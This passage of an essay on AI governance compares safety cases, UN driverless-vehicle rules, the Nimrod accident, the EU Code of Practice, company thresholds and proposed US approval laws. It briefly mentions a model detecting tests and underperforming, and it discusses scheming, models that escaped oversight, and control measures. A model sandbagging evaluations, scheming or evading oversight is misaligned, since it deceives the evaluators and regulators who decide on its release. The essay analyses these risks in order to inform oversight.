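| Evidence | Test results, analyses and records | With standard hacking tools and a whole night for each attempt, the model failed to break into any of 50 practice networks |
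| Argument | The reason why the evidence supports the claim | An unskilled attacker would depend on the model for everything, and real hospitals are harder to break into than practice networks |
| Defeater | A reason to doubt any of the above | Some hospitals may be easier to break into than practice networks |

The reviewer's job is to find more defeaters. One is the number of tests. By the rule of three, a model that failed on all 50 networks could still succeed 6% of the time. If each attempt is independent, someone who attacked 20 hospitals would then have a good chance of getting into at least one:

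1 − 0.94²⁰ ≈ 71%

To bring that chance below 5%, the model would have to succeed less than about 0.26% of the time. Showing this takes about 1,170 failures in a row.

The argument is weak too. It assumes that a hospital is harder to break into than a practice network, which is doubtful if the hospital's computers are ten years old. The testers may also have missed what the model can do with better tools, which somebody could publish a week after the release. Or the model may have detected that it was being tested and performed below its ability.

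The developer can respond to a defeater by running more tests, narrowing the claim or adding a safeguard, such as watching customers' accounts for signs of an attack. Once it relies on a safeguard, its argument no longer rests only on the model being incapable, so it also needs evidence that the safeguard works. If it can't answer a serious defeater, it should not release the model.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected developers to move, as models improved, from arguing that a model lacks dangerous capabilities to arguing that safeguards are effective or that the model will not use its capabilities to cause a catastrophe. It is already hard to argue that the strongest models lack dangerous hacking capabilities. In September 2026 the American advocacy group ARI (2026) and its allies wrote to the Senate about models that had escaped human oversight and committed "cybersecurity crimes".

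### The UN rules for driverless cars

A safety case is at the centre of the first worldwide rules for fully driverless vehicles, which a UN forum adopted on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains. The rules do not rely on the case alone. According to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), a manufacturer needs:

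- structured evidence that its driving system poses "no unreasonable risk"
- audited procedures for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life
- credible tests
- monitoring and reports on how the system performs on the road, and a data recorder in the vehicle

Each part can reveal mistakes in the others. Suppose a manufacturer argues that its cars will cope with a power cut because they treat a junction without working traffic lights as a four-way stop. A simulation with one car could support this. But when a whole fleet stops at once, as Waymo's did in San Francisco, reports from the road contradict the argument, and the manufacturer has to revise it. An auditor can check whether the company has people assigned to make such revisions.

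The rules still leave the most difficult judgement to people, because "no unreasonable risk" is not a numerical threshold. A reviewer must decide whether a remaining risk is unreasonable, much as an authority under the AI Act must decide whether one is acceptable.

After the UN vote, countries still have to bring the global regulation on driverless cars into their own law, as the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) says the rules take effect in January 2027. China, which helped draft them with the European Union, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan, is already writing more detailed mandatory standards, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

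How much protection an argued case provides may depend on who reviews it. In Europe, a public authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so a vehicle supported by the same argument could go on sale there without an official having tried to refute it.

### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod with the Ministry of Defence in the preceding years. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the accident for the government, and in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) called this safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

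The Nimrod safety case covered the risk of fire in the part of the aircraft where the actual fire probably began, but rated a fuel leak there as improbable, although the fleet had been having about 40 fuel leaks a year. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, said it was satisfied without having read the reports properly. Haddon-Cave concluded that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and so treated the safety case as paperwork.

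Nancy Leveson, who developed the STPA method described earlier, thinks the format encourages this. Because of confirmation bias, people who have to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and tend to explain away evidence that it isn't. Leveson would rather they tried to show that the system is unsafe. The danger of bias is at least as great for a frontier model, because the company that writes the case has spent heavily on the model and wants to release it before its competitors release theirs.

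Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but calling them "risk cases", making them short and having the people who operate the aircraft write them, since those people would have known about the leaks. This is good advice, but renaming and shortening the document would not stop a company from looking only for favourable evidence.

A better remedy is to make the case's authors write down the doubts as well. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each doubt, or "defeater", with its possible impact, the assumptions behind it and the reasons for including it. If the case's authors later dismiss the defeater, they have to justify that too, so a reviewer can check their reasoning. On a card for the Nimrod's fuel leaks, someone would have had to write why they thought leaks were improbable, and a mechanic could have corrected the mistake. The paper also warns that authors can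 create an "illusion of rigor" by manipulating the figures for their confidence in a claim.

Outside reviewers can also help if they do more than QinetiQ did. In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its models could not scheme, meaning secretly pursue goals of their own, because they were not good enough at stealth or at understanding their own situation. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers found that DeepMind had identified important defeaters and left them unresolved, but still expected its conclusion to hold in the near future. The reviewers did not accept the remaining risks. DeepMind also had not analysed how confident it needed to be in each claim, but the reviewers did not examine confidence because the argument had more basic problems.

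They also suggest that anyone reviewing a safety case decide which parts are weakest before reading the developer's opinion. Otherwise, the reviewer will probably worry about the same things as the developer and miss what the developer missed.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) builds on the DeepMind case and tries to improve it by relying mainly on control mechanisms, such as human oversight of the system, and less on the system's lack of ability. As a result, many of the old defeaters weaken the case less. However, the main claim sets a target of 1 in 10,000, and the paper lists as an open defeater that nobody derived this number from anything, a flaw that careful reasoning in the rest of the case cannot fix.

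No experiment like the one with auditors in Gujarat has tested whether safety cases prevent accidents. The support for them comes from the experience of industries that use them, which includes the Nimrod accident. Still, anyone who knew about the fuel leaks could have refuted the Nimrod's safety case, which would not have been possible with a file that contained only completed checklists.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

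The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning harm on a large scale. The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to help them comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. The code's safety and security chapter calls for most of the contents of a full safety case, but not in that form.

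Signatories must always consider four risks: loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, a signatory must define measurable tiers, mainly by what a model can do, including at least one tier that the current model has not reached. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for test errors and safeguard failures. If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory cannot simply go ahead with the release.

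The company explains its decision in a report to the AI Office. The Code requires it to say why it considers the risks acceptable and, in effect, to list some defeaters of its own argument, meaning foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. In the hospital example, the company could write that its conclusion would fail if someone published better hacking tools for the model, and the AI Office could then check from time to time whether anyone had.

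But each company writes its own acceptance criteria. One developer could put a model in the unacceptable tier if it breaks into 10% of the practice networks, and another only if it breaks into 50%, as long as each justifies its choice. The draft European standard for risk management has the same gap, but the stakes are higher here. The AI Office can at least question the justification, which is an advantage over internal control.

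### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Developers had capability thresholds before the Code existed. *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes them as conditional red lines, meaning that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have certain protections in place. The protections can include safeguards against misuse and better security to prevent theft of the model. Painter works for METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities.

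Such thresholds can change what a company does. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but it put the burden of proof on showing that the model hadn't, as a safety case should.

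The company can also change the threshold. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the overall risk had changed, and would announce the decision publicly. This policy lets the least careful developer influence everyone's limit, though it is understandable, since one cautious company cannot prevent a harm that a competitor's model makes possible anyway.

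A company that follows its own framework has therefore not shown that the framework is adequate. Anthropic has proposed legal minimum standards under which a developer would write its own framework for catastrophic risks, name an officer responsible for it, protect whistleblowers and confirm before each release that it had carried out the framework. Under this proposal, the developers with limits of 10% and 50% could both truthfully give that confirmation. The law would make it harder for a developer to break its commitments, and employees could report one that did, but it would not require the commitments to be adequate.

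ARI and the other signatories of the letter to the Senate want the government, "not AI companies", to set binding standards, and they want independent audits to be mandatory. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) gives a fuller plan that combines federal standards with outside assurance and public disclosure. If the government set the limit, the developer that chose 50% could fail an assessment even if it had fully followed its own policy. The government would still have to work out what the limit should be, and officials know less about the models than the companies do. They could start by publishing the limits that companies use now and asking the companies to defend the differences.

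### An agency that can say no

Developers need the FDA's permission to sell a new drug, and several politicians and AI company leaders now want a similar requirement for frontier models. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which the government requires a minimum of experiments and grants licences based at least partly on the results.

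Carpenter and Ezell think that simply copying this system would suit frontier AI poorly, for four reasons:

- It is hard to define the product. A drug is a fixed substance, while the same model can behave quite differently with new tools or instructions.
- The harms are deeply uncertain. Drug trials look for illness and death among the patients, but nobody has a complete list of what a frontier model might do.
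- Risks can spread. A bad drug mainly harms those who take it, whereas a model can harm people who never use it.
- Many companies share the work of developing, adapting and selling a system, so it is unclear which of them needs the licence.

These are good objections to an agency that would approve a model once and never review it again. They are weaker against approval of a specific version for specific uses, with a new review when either changes. Carpenter and Ezell expect that experience with other kinds of AI regulation, and better tests, could solve some of the problems. The FDA also developed its present trials over decades, often after disasters.

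Approval before public release may also come too late. Unlike a drug stored in a laboratory, an unreleased model can cause harm, because a company can use it internally for months and a thief can copy it. An agency for AI would have to deal with models well before they went on sale.

### The American proposals of late 2026

The American government can already see some models early through a voluntary 30-day review, which President Trump set up by order in June 2026. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a release. The White House finished a framework for the tests in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September, so outsiders could not know what a model had to do to pass.

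Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that standards for controlling the models are due in January. The companies will therefore hire the auditors before there are agreed standards to audit against. They will also choose the auditors themselves, like the factories in Gujarat. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as "nonbinding".

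*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would go further, though none is law yet. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, from early December, comes closest to the FDA's system because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would test the models. The FRONTIER Act also relies on such organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards.

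The third proposal, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. This addresses the danger a model can pose before it goes on sale. The act would also provide for government safety standards and let the regulator limit how fast a company's models become more capable. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect, and several generations of models could appear in that time.

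Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants a similar law. In June 2026 he compared AI with cars, aeroplanes and drugs and wrote that the government should block or reverse the release of models that failed "high standards of safety" (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In November he outlined such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The law would require risk assessments and outside tests, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government stop risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

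Anthropic will meanwhile observe its own waiting period of 14 days, which Amodei says could become longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days gives some idea of how much more a company may be willing to do if its competitors have to do it too.

### Cost, capacity and capture

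Critics object first to the burden of approval. Londono's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, favours light rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation, and points out that any law has to survive a presidential veto. Patients can die waiting for a good drug, and a delayed model might have helped somebody find one. But if legislators defined frontier models narrowly, an approval rule would affect few companies, and most start-ups would never have to apply. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers.

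The same document considers whether evaluators would have enough staff. It examines a framework in which a government evaluator must test each model before release but cannot block it, and the developer may go ahead if the evaluator misses a deadline. An understaffed evaluator would then check very little. If the law instead made developers wait until the agency finished, a staff shortage would delay safe models along with dangerous ones. Legislators have to choose between these risks, and they have to pay for enough testers either way.

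Some critics also suspect that the companies want rules that serve their own interests. A large company can afford an approval process that might keep a smaller rival out. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

Capture can also make rules too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticises a draft bill that Anthropic circulated among lawmakers and that leaked in October. He considers the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it might have made a dangerous release even harder to stop legally. Amodei's outline six weeks later was considerably stricter. Lawmakers can judge each text by what it would require of Anthropic, whatever they think of the company's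 motives.

An approval agency can also come to depend on the companies it reviews without bribery or bad intentions. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of the certification work to Boeing employees. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly notice and correct a fault in a new flight control program, so it rated the fault as less than catastrophic. That rating allowed the program to rely on a single sensor. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The FAA had decades of accident data and the power to refuse approval, but it did not challenge Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond.

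### The four forms of review compared

Legislators can combine these forms of review. The UN driving rules use a safety case together with audits and results from the road, and an approval agency could ask for a safety case before it decides. The table lists the forms separately because they require different knowledge and fail in different ways.

| | What people must know beforehand | Who bears the burden of proof | When it can catch harm | How it fails |
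|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity assessment | The hazards, how to measure them and an acceptable limit | The provider, until it follows a harmonised standard; then the authority | Before release, if the requirements cover the danger | The system meets requirements that overlook the danger or set no limit |
| Outcome-based review | Which results matter, how to count them and what to compare them with | Usually the regulator, who has to show that results are bad | After the first people have suffered it | The harm is hidden, too rare to measure or impossible to undo, or companies game the measure |
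| Safety case | How the system could cause harm in its setting, and how much risk is acceptable | The developer, who has to answer every serious doubt | Before release, if someone thinks of the danger | The authors look only for support, and the reviewer does not challenge them |
| Prior approval | Which tests predict harm, and which results justify a licence | The developer, until the agency approves | Before release, if the tests reveal the danger | The agency lacks staff or relies on the developer's assumptions, or it holds back useful systems |
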